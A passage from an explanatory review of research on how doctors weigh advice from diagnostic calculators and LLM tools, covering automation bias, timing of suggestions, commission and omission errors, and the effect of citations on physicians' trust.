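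best weight = (doctor's typical error)² ÷ [(doctor's typical error)² + (tool's typical error)²]

If the woman's GP typically misses by 4 points, the best response to the 8% depends on the tool as follows:

| Tool's typical error | Best weight of advice | Where the GP should finish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.8 | 6.8% |
| 4 points | 0.5 | 5.0% |
| 8 points | 0.2 | 3.2% |

When the doctor and the tool are equally accurate, moving halfway to the tool's estimate cuts the typical error from 4 points to about 2.8, because their mistakes partly cancel out. In that case, a GP who moved to 5.2% would be adjusting by almost exactly the right amount. The same move would be too small with the most accurate tool in the table and too large with the least accurate.

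If the tool's estimate reflects the opinion in the doctor's note, the two estimates are likely to be wrong in the same way, and averaging them removes less of the error than if they were independent.

Pálfi and colleagues argue that the best weight in their experiment was close to 1. They had written the cases using only facts that QCancer takes into account, so the GPs had no extra information about the patients. On this view, most of the GPs who ignored QCancer were making a mistake. The argument is strong for the written cases, though the patients were invented and QCancer's own figures were the only standard of accuracy. It is weaker for a real visit, where the woman's GP can see that she looks pale and may know that she has rarely come to see him before. If the calculator doesn't use those facts, he has good reason to keep some of his own estimate. How much he should keep depends on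 how well he reads such signs, which the experiment did not measure.

How much weight a GP should give to advice also varies from case to case. Two GPs could both have an average weight of advice of 0.5, one by adopting good advice and dismissing bad advice, and the other by adopting or dismissing advice at random. To tell them apart, researchers have to include advice they know to be wrong, but all the advice in this experiment was genuine output from a validated calculator. The experiment found that GPs are willing to revise their estimates, which is encouraging if the calculator is good, but it did not test whether they would notice a bad figure.

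People can learn how much to trust an adviser when they find out who was right. In a general-knowledge experiment that Pálfi and colleagues cite, volunteers gave good advisers an average weight of 0.52 and poor ones 0.26. GPs get far less feedback about cancer, because they see few patients who have it. Pálfi and colleagues find this reassuring, since a GP is unlikely to lose faith in a good calculator after seeing it make a few mistakes. But the lack of feedback would also make it hard to discover that a calculator was poor.

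There are also reasons to think that GPs in ordinary practice would give the calculator less weight than these volunteers did. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study they knew was about algorithms, so they may have been unusually open to advice from one. They also knew that the researchers could compare their first answers with QCancer's, which may have made some of them anxious to agree with it.

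### Why a recorded first estimate can hide anchoring

In this experiment, GPs always gave their own estimate before seeing the calculator's. If that estimate acted as an anchor, it pulled the final answer towards 2% and away from the calculator's 8%. During a visit, a GP doesn't normally write down a percentage before looking at the screen, so the calculator's figure may be the first one they consider. Pálfi and colleagues expect that GPs who had not committed to an estimate would finish closer to the calculator's, so in this respect their design may understate the calculator's influence.

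Researchers can test the effect of timing by varying whether doctors see the advice before or after making their own estimate. A doctor who sees the advice first gives no independent initial estimate, so researchers can't calculate a weight of advice for that doctor. They can only compare the average answers of the two groups. Several teams have run experiments on timing, but they used lists of possible diagnoses instead of percentages.

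### Suggestions before or after the doctor's own diagnosis

Doctors think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds of hearing the problem, and those first ideas guide what they ask. In earlier research by Kostopoulou's group, GPs who did not mention cancer after reading a short description of the patient were less likely to diagnose it at the end. Advice given only after the doctor finishes may therefore come too late. Doctors may also never open the tool. In a trial of Isabel, a program that lists possible diagnoses, junior doctors sought and read its advice only about 2% of the time.

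Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, tested whether GPs would diagnose more accurately if they saw a list of possible diagnoses at the start. They gave 297 GPs in England nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In each case, a disease more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms. One patient, for example, had ovarian cancer, which a GP could mistake for irritable bowel syndrome. The GPs worked online while a researcher on the phone answered their questions about history, examination and tests.

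The researchers randomly assigned the GPs to three groups. GPs who worked unaided chose the correct diagnosis in 63% of cases. Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions were correct in 69%. The third group committed to a diagnosis and a plan, then saw the diagnoses that their questions had not yet ruled out, and could ask more or change their answer. They were correct in 65%. Only the early list's advantage over no list was statistically significant. The researchers did not compare the early and late lists directly, so the trial is only suggestive about which timing is better. The early list's six-point gain amounts to one more correct diagnosis for every 17 patients of similar difficulty, but this estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 9 to 146 patients.

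The early list was close to ideal. It contained 17 diagnoses on average and always included the right one. The order was random, so no disease was consistently favoured by being at the top. The list stayed on screen for at least 20 seconds, and GPs had to confirm that they had read it. Few products would require this of a busy doctor, and a real tool would sometimes leave out the patient's disease.

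The group then built a prototype and tested it in conditions much closer to a real visit. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), 34 London GPs saw actors playing patients in 10-minute slots in a mock consulting room. Each GP saw six patients with the usual record software and, on a later day, six others with the prototype, which displayed a list of possible diagnoses as soon as the GP entered the reason for the visit. The prototype put common diseases first and reordered the list as the GP recorded symptoms. The GPs' working diagnosis was correct in 49.5% of visits without the prototype and 58.3% with it.

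Visits averaged 13.7 minutes without the prototype and 14.4 minutes with it, and the number of tests rose from 2.5 to 2.8 per patient. Neither change was statistically significant, but with so few GPs, the results are compatible with as much as 1.7 extra minutes per visit, which would matter in a 10-minute slot. The prototype session always came second, so the GPs could have improved through practice. The researchers looked for improvement within each session and found none, which makes practice a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The GPs' certainty about their diagnoses rose from 7.6 to 8.0 out of 10, although they were still wrong in about four visits out of ten.

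### An LLM as first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues varied when physicians saw an LLM's analysis. In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for discussing a diagnosis. Some physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The others first worked out their answers using ordinary references such as Google or PubMed, then pasted them into the model along with the case. In both groups, the model could then compare the two views.

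Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% on a scale that covered their reasoning, final diagnosis and next steps. Those who answered on their own first scored 82% after seeing the AI, up from 75% before. The three-point difference between the groups could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

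The AI-first physicians may still have anchored on the model's answer. The model scored 87% without any physician, so in most cases anchoring would have pulled them towards a better answer. Seeing the AI's answer first would be more dangerous with a less accurate model, or with a patient whose key symptom nobody had mentioned.

The two arrangements also differ in what researchers can measure. When the AI came second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so Everett and colleagues could tell that using the AI had sometimes made physicians' answers worse. In the AI-first group, nobody knows what the physicians would have answered alone, so researchers can't tell whether seeing the AI's list first kept any of them from thinking of the right disease.

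Limited evidence suggests that the physicians did not simply copy the model. In 29 cases from each group, Everett and colleagues checked whether all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list. They did in only 3% of AI-first cases, even though those physicians apparently had the model's five diagnoses in front of them. The figure was 48% when the physician answered first, probably because the model copied from the physician's answers, as the models tested by Lopez and colleagues did. Consulting the AI second therefore protects the physician's first judgement but can make the AI's less independent.

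Almost all of these physicians were internal-medicine specialists, and only two practised family medicine. They had the complete facts of each case and spent over 10 minutes on it, longer than many GPs have for the whole visit. GPT-4 is also an old model now. Of the results, the trade-off between an independent doctor and an independent AI seems most likely to carry over, because it comes from the order of events rather than the particular model.

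*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared AI advice given after physicians had reached a diagnosis with advice given while they were still reasoning. Accuracy rose substantially with both. Junior specialists who consulted the AI after making a diagnosis corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of their initial mistakes, but occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis. The physicians who used the AI during their reasoning included residents, who are still in training, so differences between the groups may reflect experience as well as timing.

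### Whether early suggestions narrowed or widened the differential

Most of these experiments scored the diagnosis doctors chose, not how many they were considering. The clearest evidence on the differential comes from Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*. They recruited 190 people from Canadian medical schools, about a third each medical students, residents and practising physicians in internal or emergency medicine. For each of 16 written cases, participants read only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, listed as many diagnoses as they thought relevant, and later revised the list twice. Half used Isabel before reading the rest of the case, and half used it afterwards.

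| Stage | Diagnoses listed | Correct diagnosis on the list |
|---|---|---|
| **Isabel early:** complaint only | 5.6 | 12% |
| after Isabel | 8.0 | 19% |
| after the full case | 7.1 | 25% |
| **Isabel late:** complaint only | 5.1 | 11% |
| after the full case | 5.3 | 21% |
| after Isabel | 6.2 | 30% |

People who used the diagnostic tool Isabel early, before reading the full case, added more than two diagnoses to their lists on average, while those who used it late added fewer than one. The early group removed some diagnoses after reading the case but still finished with longer lists. The late group's final lists included the correct diagnosis more often, by 5 percentage points.

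A longer list is useful only if it is more likely to contain the patient's disease, and the early suggestions seem to have helped experienced doctors little in the end. After reading the full case, practising physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 25% of cases, whether they had used Isabel early or had not yet used it. The late group then reached 30% with its help. Students gained much more from early use, finishing at 24%, compared with 13% for students who had read the full case without Isabel. Sibbald and colleagues did not test these comparisons, so the differences are only a rough guide.

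The late advantage also needs some caution. The study had no control group that went back over its list without Isabel's help, so part of the gain may come from thinking again. When the researchers registered the trial, they predicted that early use would bring the largest improvements, according to its public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*. In the published paper, they instead predicted that early use would lengthen the list and late use would improve accuracy, which is closer to what happened.

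Kostopoulou's 2014 trial seems to show the opposite, since the early list was the one that helped. This is possibly because her GPs had to decide what to ask, while Sibbald's participants received every fact whether or not they had thought of the right disease. A list that reminds the woman's GP of bowel cancer before he takes the history may prompt him to ask about weight loss, which a complete written case would already mention. The 2014 trial only partly supports this explanation. The early list did not cut the GPs' search short, but they did not detectably ask more questions or take longer either, so any benefit must have come from asking different questions or interpreting the answers differently.

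The prototype also did not clearly lengthen the list of alternatives that GPs had in mind at the end of a visit. In the experiment with actors, GPs named the correct disease as an alternative rather than as their working diagnosis in 19 of 204 visits without the prototype and 19 of 204 with it. The improvement came from GPs choosing the correct disease as their working diagnosis more often.

All of these early suggestions were lists of many diseases. A booking form that labels the woman's problem "digestive upset, routine" also reaches the GP early, but it gives him only one explanation and a reason not to hurry. The finding that a list of 17 diagnoses helps GPs doesn't show that a single label would help them, and it could easily have the opposite effect.

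Late suggestions also took more time in Sibbald's study, where participants spent an average of 189 seconds on Isabel when they used it late and 89 seconds when they used it early. In an earlier Isabel study, *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, clinicians also saw the suggestions after recording their own decisions. They made fewer errors of omission afterwards and took a median of only one minute to read the suggestions and make changes. Consultants took 42 seconds and medical students almost four minutes. A GP who took as long as Sibbald's late group would spend nearly a third of a 10-minute appointment checking a diagnosis they had already made.

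## How clinicians come to accept a wrong diagnosis

A doctor who gives weight to a tool's answer sometimes gives up a better one of his own. If the woman with bowel trouble has cancer, and her GP suspects it but drops the stool test because an LLM ranks IBS first, the GP has made a commission error. Researchers also call this a negative consultation, because he was right before he consulted the tool and wrong afterwards.

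Researchers can identify negative consultations, in which a clinician abandons a correct decision for wrong advice, only by recording the clinician's answer before and after the advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, an article about radiotherapy software, cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which this happened in 6% of cases. That percentage depends partly on how often the system was wrong and how often the clinicians started out right, so it doesn't measure how readily clinicians gave way. It would be 0% for a system that was never wrong, even if clinicians accepted all its advice.

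Two other measures avoid this problem by counting only the decisions in which one of the two was right and the other wrong:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times the doctor adopted the tool's correct answer ÷ times the doctor was wrong at first and the tool was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = times the doctor kept a correct answer ÷ times the doctor was right at first and the tool was wrong

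A doctor who always followed the tool would have a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 100% and a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 0%, and one who always ignored it would have the reverse. The ideal is 100% on both, but a doctor could reach it only by knowing, at every disagreement, whether they or the tool was right.

### How accuracy can rise while doctors lose correct answers

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used both measures in an experiment with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The researchers built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, gives the most relevant passages to an LLM, and displays the LLM's answer with the passages it cites. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer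 and citations, judged whether each cited passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their choice. This produced 736 decisions.

The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 improving and one getting worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The rise in accuracy reflects only the net gain of 87 correct answers out of 736, or 11.8%. It would have been the same if they had corrected 87 answers and made no new errors.

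The average also gives every question the same weight. If the tool leads a physician to correct a mistake about treating acne but abandon a correct diagnosis of melanoma, the two changes cancel out, although the patient with melanoma would have been much better off without the tool.

The counts that Chanda and colleagues report make it possible to work out how often the physicians and CORA were right about the same question:

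| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right at first** | 473 | 48 |
| **Physician wrong at first** | 171 | 44 |

The physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions where only CORA was right (a RAIR of 64.3%) and kept their own in 31 of the 48 where only they were right (an RSR of 64.6%). They were about as good at resisting wrong advice as at accepting correct advice. Their accuracy improved overall because CORA was right more often than they were, so they had over three times as many chances to correct a mistake as to make a new one. The same habits of reliance can be harmful with a less accurate tool. If the 171 and the 48 had been reversed, the physicians would have corrected about 31 answers and spoiled about 61, lowering their average accuracy.

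Some of the improvement could have come from a second look at the question, because every physician answered alone and then again with CORA, and no group reconsidered without it. But in the 44 decisions where the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, none of the final answers was right. A second look alone seems to have corrected little, unless CORA's wrong answer discouraged physicians from reconsidering carefully.

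Of the 23 correct answers that physicians changed to wrong ones, 17 came from decisions in which CORA was wrong. In the other six, the physician and CORA had apparently agreed on the right answer and the physician changed it anyway, perhaps after second thoughts or by mistake. Counting all 23 as commission errors would slightly overstate how often physicians followed bad advice.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

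Developers add citations so that doctors can check an LLM's answer against a source. Chanda and colleagues found that the physicians' response to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported its answer:

| | Citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own correct answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

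When CORA was wrong and no citation seemed to support it, the physicians almost always kept their own correct answer. When a citation did seem to support the wrong answer, they gave up their own in 15 of 23 decisions.

A cited passage can be accurate and on the right subject without proving the answer. In the woman's case, an LLM might cite a guideline that lists bloating, cramps and loose stools as common symptoms of IBS. Her GP checks the passage and finds that it matches her symptoms. But bowel cancer can also cause loose stools, and the passage does not rule it out or help him decide whether she needs a test. After checking the source, he may feel more certain of the wrong diagnosis than if the LLM had given none.

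The comparison for wrong answers covers only 48 decisions. The 34.8% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 17.2% to 52.6%, and it would have been 47.8% if physicians had kept three more of their 23 answers. The gap between the two columns is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is very uncertain.

The finding is also only an association, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign physicians to see good citations, bad ones or none. The physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who already doubted her own choice may have been quicker both to accept the passage and to switch. Hard questions could have the same effect, because physicians would be less sure of their answers and less able to spot a weak source. In either case, removing the citations would not have saved all 15 answers. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an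 experiment that would vary citation quality separately from the correctness of the answer.

Other research they cite makes some causal effect plausible. In one study, citations raised people's stated trust in LLM answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random, though the participants were not experts and made no medical decisions. In another, heatmaps showing which part of an image had influenced an AI system made radiologists quicker to defer to its diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong.

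Physicians had good reason to trust an answer with a supporting citation. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The table shows a similar pattern in disagreements where either the physician or CORA was right. CORA was right in 121 of 144 such decisions with apparent support and in 50 of 75 without. Switching to CORA's answer was therefore the better bet with or without apparent support, and physicians who always switched would have had more correct answers overall, despite losing all 48 that they had right. The 15 correct answers they did lose are hard to blame on carelessness, because they came from relying on a signal that is usually right.

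The experiment also made checking citations easier than it would be in a clinic. The software highlighted the relevant sentences, no question had more than five citations, and physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue. A GP with six minutes for the woman's bowel problem may see that there are citations and not open them. On the other hand, Chanda and colleagues hid the names of the sources, and a well-known guideline's name might persuade a GP more than the passage alone. They also used only questions for which CORA classified the material it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the question bank. Many primary-care questions would probably fall outside that group.

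### Physicians trained to question AI

If doctors accept wrong answers because they don't understand how LLMs fail, training might protect them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published by Qazi and colleagues in NEJM AI, reports a randomised trial of physicians who had already had such training. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, and all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

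Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary medical references available. Half received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% in both groups did, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored each answer's list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

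| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw difference is one group's average minus the other's. The adjusted difference comes from a statistical model, which typically accounts for factors such as case difficulty. Both differences average over all six cases, although the advice was flawed in only three. If the whole raw difference came from those three, the difference within them would be about 23 points for the reasoning score and 29 points for the first-choice diagnosis. The true figures could be lower, because physicians who noticed a planted error may have stopped trusting the good advice in the other cases.

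Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors worsened the physicians' performance by inducing automation bias. The trial doesn't fully establish that, because no group worked without AI. If physicians would score 75% on a case unaided and 85% with correct advice, a physician who spotted the planted error, ignored it and diagnosed the case alone would score 10 points below the group given correct advice, despite making no commission error. So the groups' scores differed both because wrong advice misled some physicians and because others lost the help that correct advice would have given them. The trial can't show how much each effect contributed. The researchers also couldn't calculate RAIR or RSR, because the trial compared two groups rather than each physician's answers before and after the advice.

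As Sánchez points out, every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. It therefore isn't evidence that training doesn't work, only that physicians were still vulnerable after 20 hours of it. They also had over 12 minutes per case and nothing on screen apart from the case and the references. The model is now old, and the errors were far more common than a developer would want in a real product. But rarer errors might be harder to catch, because doctors would have less reason to expect them. A later trial tested whether warnings could help.

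### The 26% figure and older reviews

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, published long before doctors used LLMs, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the research on automation bias and found that few studies had tested it statistically against a control condition. They also found that researchers reported it in very different ways. The published figures for how often tools mislead doctors therefore measure different things and don't provide a single rate.

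The most familiar of these numbers is 26%, which articles about medical AI often quote as the increase in wrong decisions when a tool gives wrong advice. It probably comes from *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review of research from several fields with a focus on healthcare. The figure is probably a relative increase, which would make it smaller than it sounds. If doctors make the wrong decision in 20 of every 100 cases on their own, a relative increase of 26% would bring that to about 25, whereas an increase of 26 percentage points would bring it to 46. The figure also applies only when the advice is wrong. Goddard and colleagues note that most research found clinicians performed better overall with decision support, which articles that quote the 26% often leave out. Because the review dates from 2011, it also provides no estimate of the effect of an LLM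 that explains its answer in fluent prose.

Some older evidence comes from electrocardiogram machines, which are more familiar in general practice. Many print an automated reading of the patient's heart rhythm. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease, cites a study of readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Clinicians caught the other three-quarters of the errors, but they had the trace in front of them and could compare it with the printed reading.

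Clinicians seem much more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when it is hard to check. Research on pilots and other operators had generally linked automation bias to monitoring a system while doing several other tasks. Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where verifying the answer took a lot of mental work. Sánchez suggests a similar explanation for why AI has helped doctors more in colonoscopy than in open-ended diagnosis, although nobody has tested it directly. When software marks a possible polyp on a screen, the doctor can look at the spot and decide. When an LLM suggests IBS, the woman's GP can check the suggestion only by going back over her symptoms, her age and the tests she hasn't had, which is almost as much work as making the diagnosis himself.

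The source of the advice may matter less than the name "automation bias" suggests. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. The GP might have dropped the stool test just as easily if a hospital specialist had told him on the phone that it sounded like IBS. The main difference is that he can ask an LLM about every patient.

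### Experienced radiologists

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early and much-quoted test of the expectation that experienced doctors are better at recognising a wrong answer. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

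| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got over half of the mammograms wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. Eleven of the 27 radiologists were in this group, and they had read mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging.

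The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the drop in accuracy partly reflects the help they got from correct suggestions. It therefore does not measure how many ratings the wrong suggestions changed from right to wrong. Sánchez adds that wrong suggestions were much more frequent than in systems used in clinics, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is better evidence that experience reduces the effect than of how large the effect would be in practice.

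How far this applies to GPs depends on what counts as experience. A radiologist who reads mammograms every day makes the same judgement thousands of times. A GP with twenty years in practice has seen many patients with loose stools, but few with coeliac disease and very few with some rarer conditions. His experience will probably help him when a tool is wrong about a common problem, but when it is wrong about a disease he has met once, he may respond more like the inexperienced radiologists.

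Experience also seems to help less when the AI's advice comes first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia University article about research there, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI system if they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong among physicians when the recommendation came with an explanation written by an LLM. A GP who reaches a diagnosis before reading the explanation at least has his own view to weigh against it.

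### Learning from what happens to patients

Doctors might also learn to distrust a bad tool by seeing what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this under conditions that should have made such learning easy. They asked physicians recruited through an online survey platform to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

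In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether their label was "high" or "low", so the labels were no guide to which patients the drug would help. The physicians nevertheless gave it to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones.

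The physicians' own decisions made the labels look accurate. Because they treated more of the 30 "high" patients, about 19 of those patients would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low" patients. To detect this, a physician had to compare only the treated patients and notice that about 70% recovered in each group. The physicians also left only about three "high" patients untreated, so they learned little about how "high" patients would do without the drug.

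In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. The physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the "low" group. This time, the two groups recovered equally often, so the labels did not seem to predict recovery. But the physicians would have seen about 16 "high" patients recover after taking the drug, and only about eight "low" ones. They seem to have counted those successes and given too little weight to the patients who recovered without treatment.

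In the first experiment, the physicians also rated the AI's reliability and answered questions about their attitude to AI in general. Neither measure predicted how closely they followed the labels. Surveys that ask doctors whether they trust AI may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it.

The task was very artificial, because it concerned a treatment, not a diagnosis, and the physicians knew nothing about the disease or the patients apart from the label. As Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, following an official-looking classification can be sensible when no other information is available, and nobody had told the physicians that it might be wrong. The experiments had no group that saw the same patients without labels. An earlier study by the team found the same pattern in ordinary internet users, who had not been told that the labels came from AI, so the problem probably affects learning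 from experience in general. About a quarter of the physicians worked in general medicine, but the published results do not separate them from the rest.

In other respects, a GP has a harder task than these physicians did, because he gets little feedback. If the woman's symptoms ease for a few weeks, as bowel symptoms often do, he may conclude that the LLM was right about IBS. If he orders cancer tests only for patients a tool flags, the first cancers he finds will all be in flagged patients, and the tool will look better than it is.

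### Good advice that physicians do not use

Doctors can also miss a diagnosis by ignoring a tool's correct suggestion. The best-known evidence comes from a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023, they gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 and their usual references, and half had only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial ruled out a large benefit but not a modest one.

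GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers gave it the same cases without a physician. The physicians scored far lower than they would have by copying its answers, even though all 22 whose transcripts survived had used it.

Goh and colleagues did not test why GPT-4's advantage disappeared. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would be a low RAIR, or they may have asked narrower questions and so never received those suggestions. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts and pasted in the full case, while over half of the physicians used LLMs less than once a month or had never used one. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because it gave points for writing out the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which an LLM does quickly and a physician with nine minutes per case might cut short. The 16-point advantage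 is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points.

This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the model is old and only one of the 50 physicians practised family medicine. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians came within a few points of the model's score, so a different way of working with it may have closed much of the gap. But doctors still ignore some good advice, as clinicians in the Kenyan clinics did with some of their alerts. In the CORA experiment, physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where CORA had the right one. They lost more than three times as many correct answers this way as they did by following its wrong advice.

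If those physicians had accepted every answer from CORA, they would have been right in 644 decisions instead of 608. They would also have given up 48 correct answers instead of 23. These totals don't show that they should have trusted CORA more, because they could not have known in advance that the gain would outweigh the loss. A GP deciding how far to trust a tool rarely has a table like the one above. He knows that the tool disagrees with him about a patient, but he usually doesn't know how often it has been right about similar patients.

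## How a suggestion or alert can end the search too early

A GP can miss an illness without following any wrong advice if a diagnostic tool's suggestion is right but incomplete, or if the tool shows nothing at all. In either case, the GP has no conflicting answer to compare with their own, so no disagreement prompts them to look again.

Suppose the woman with bowel trouble has two unrelated illnesses: IBS, which causes her loose stools, and an underactive thyroid, which makes her tired. Her GP describes her symptoms to an LLM, which lists IBS first. People with IBS often feel tired too, so IBS seems to explain all her symptoms. The GP doesn't order a thyroid test or ask whether she feels the cold more than she used to. This is premature closure, even though she does have IBS.

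He could also miss the thyroid problem because no alert appears, which is called an omission error. Suppose his record software flags tired patients who have had no thyroid test in the past year, but only if the doctor picks "tiredness" from a list of symptoms. He has typed "tired 2 months" in the note instead, so he gets no alert, assumes she has had the test, and moves on to her knee.

She goes home without the test in both versions, but the two failures need different fixes. A longer list of diagnoses might have helped the GP who stopped at IBS, while the GP who relied on the alert needed to know that the rule had never run. An empty screen can mean that the software checked and correctly found nothing, checked and missed the problem, lacked the necessary facts, or didn't check at all.

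### An experiment with missing alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested what happens when people have alerts but one fails to appear. They gave 120 Australian medical students, all in the last two years of their degree, nine written cases and a simulated prescribing system. Each case came with a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The students could look up any medicine in a standard reference. The researchers told them the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, so they should always check.

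Each student worked through three cases without alerts, three with correct alerts, and three in which the software flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one.

| What the software did | Cases in which students missed the dangerous medicine |
|---|---|
| Gave no alerts, and students knew this | 49.1% |
| Flagged the dangerous medicine | 8.3% |
| Flagged only a safe medicine | 77.8% |

The students did much worse with failing software than with none, probably because many of them let the alerts replace their own checks. However, students withheld the safe medicine in 64.3% of the cases where the software wrongly flagged it, and some may have stopped looking because they thought they had found the problem. That would be premature closure rather than trust that the software would flag any other problem. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because no case had a missing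 alert without a false one. The researchers also advised students to use the drug reference when there were no alerts, and that reminder may explain part of the gap.

By the same figures, an imperfect alert can still be worth having. If software flagged 90% of dangerous prescriptions and its users responded as these students did, they would miss 8.3% of the flagged ones and 77.8% of the others. That is about 15% overall, compared with 49% without software. They would miss more with the software than without it only if it failed to flag more than about 59% of dangerous prescriptions. This calculation leaves out the harm from withholding safe medicines. It also assumes that people wouldn't trust more accurate software more than the students trusted theirs, which is doubtful. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which people became worse at catching automation failures when the automation was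 highly accurate.

The students had little prescribing experience and were not treating real patients, so the percentages are a poor guide to what GPs would do. A choice of medicines from a list is also easier to check than a diagnosis. But the experiment does show that people can overlook a serious problem even when what they need to find it is on the same screen.

Lyell and colleagues cite similar evidence from radiology, where two studies of software that marks possible cancers on mammograms both found omission errors. Reading an image is a very different task from taking a history, so these studies don't show that a GP would overlook a second illness. Lyell and colleagues also cite experiments in which some people made automation errors after looking at all the information they needed. A GP might therefore open an old blood result and still not take in what it means.

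### When AI Consult runs and when it interrupts

Developers can reduce omission errors by making a tool check more often, but they must then decide which problems justify an interruption. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, made these choices for an LLM tool called AI Consult. Most of the researchers came from Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI made the underlying model and funded the study. Penda's clinicians are mainly clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice.

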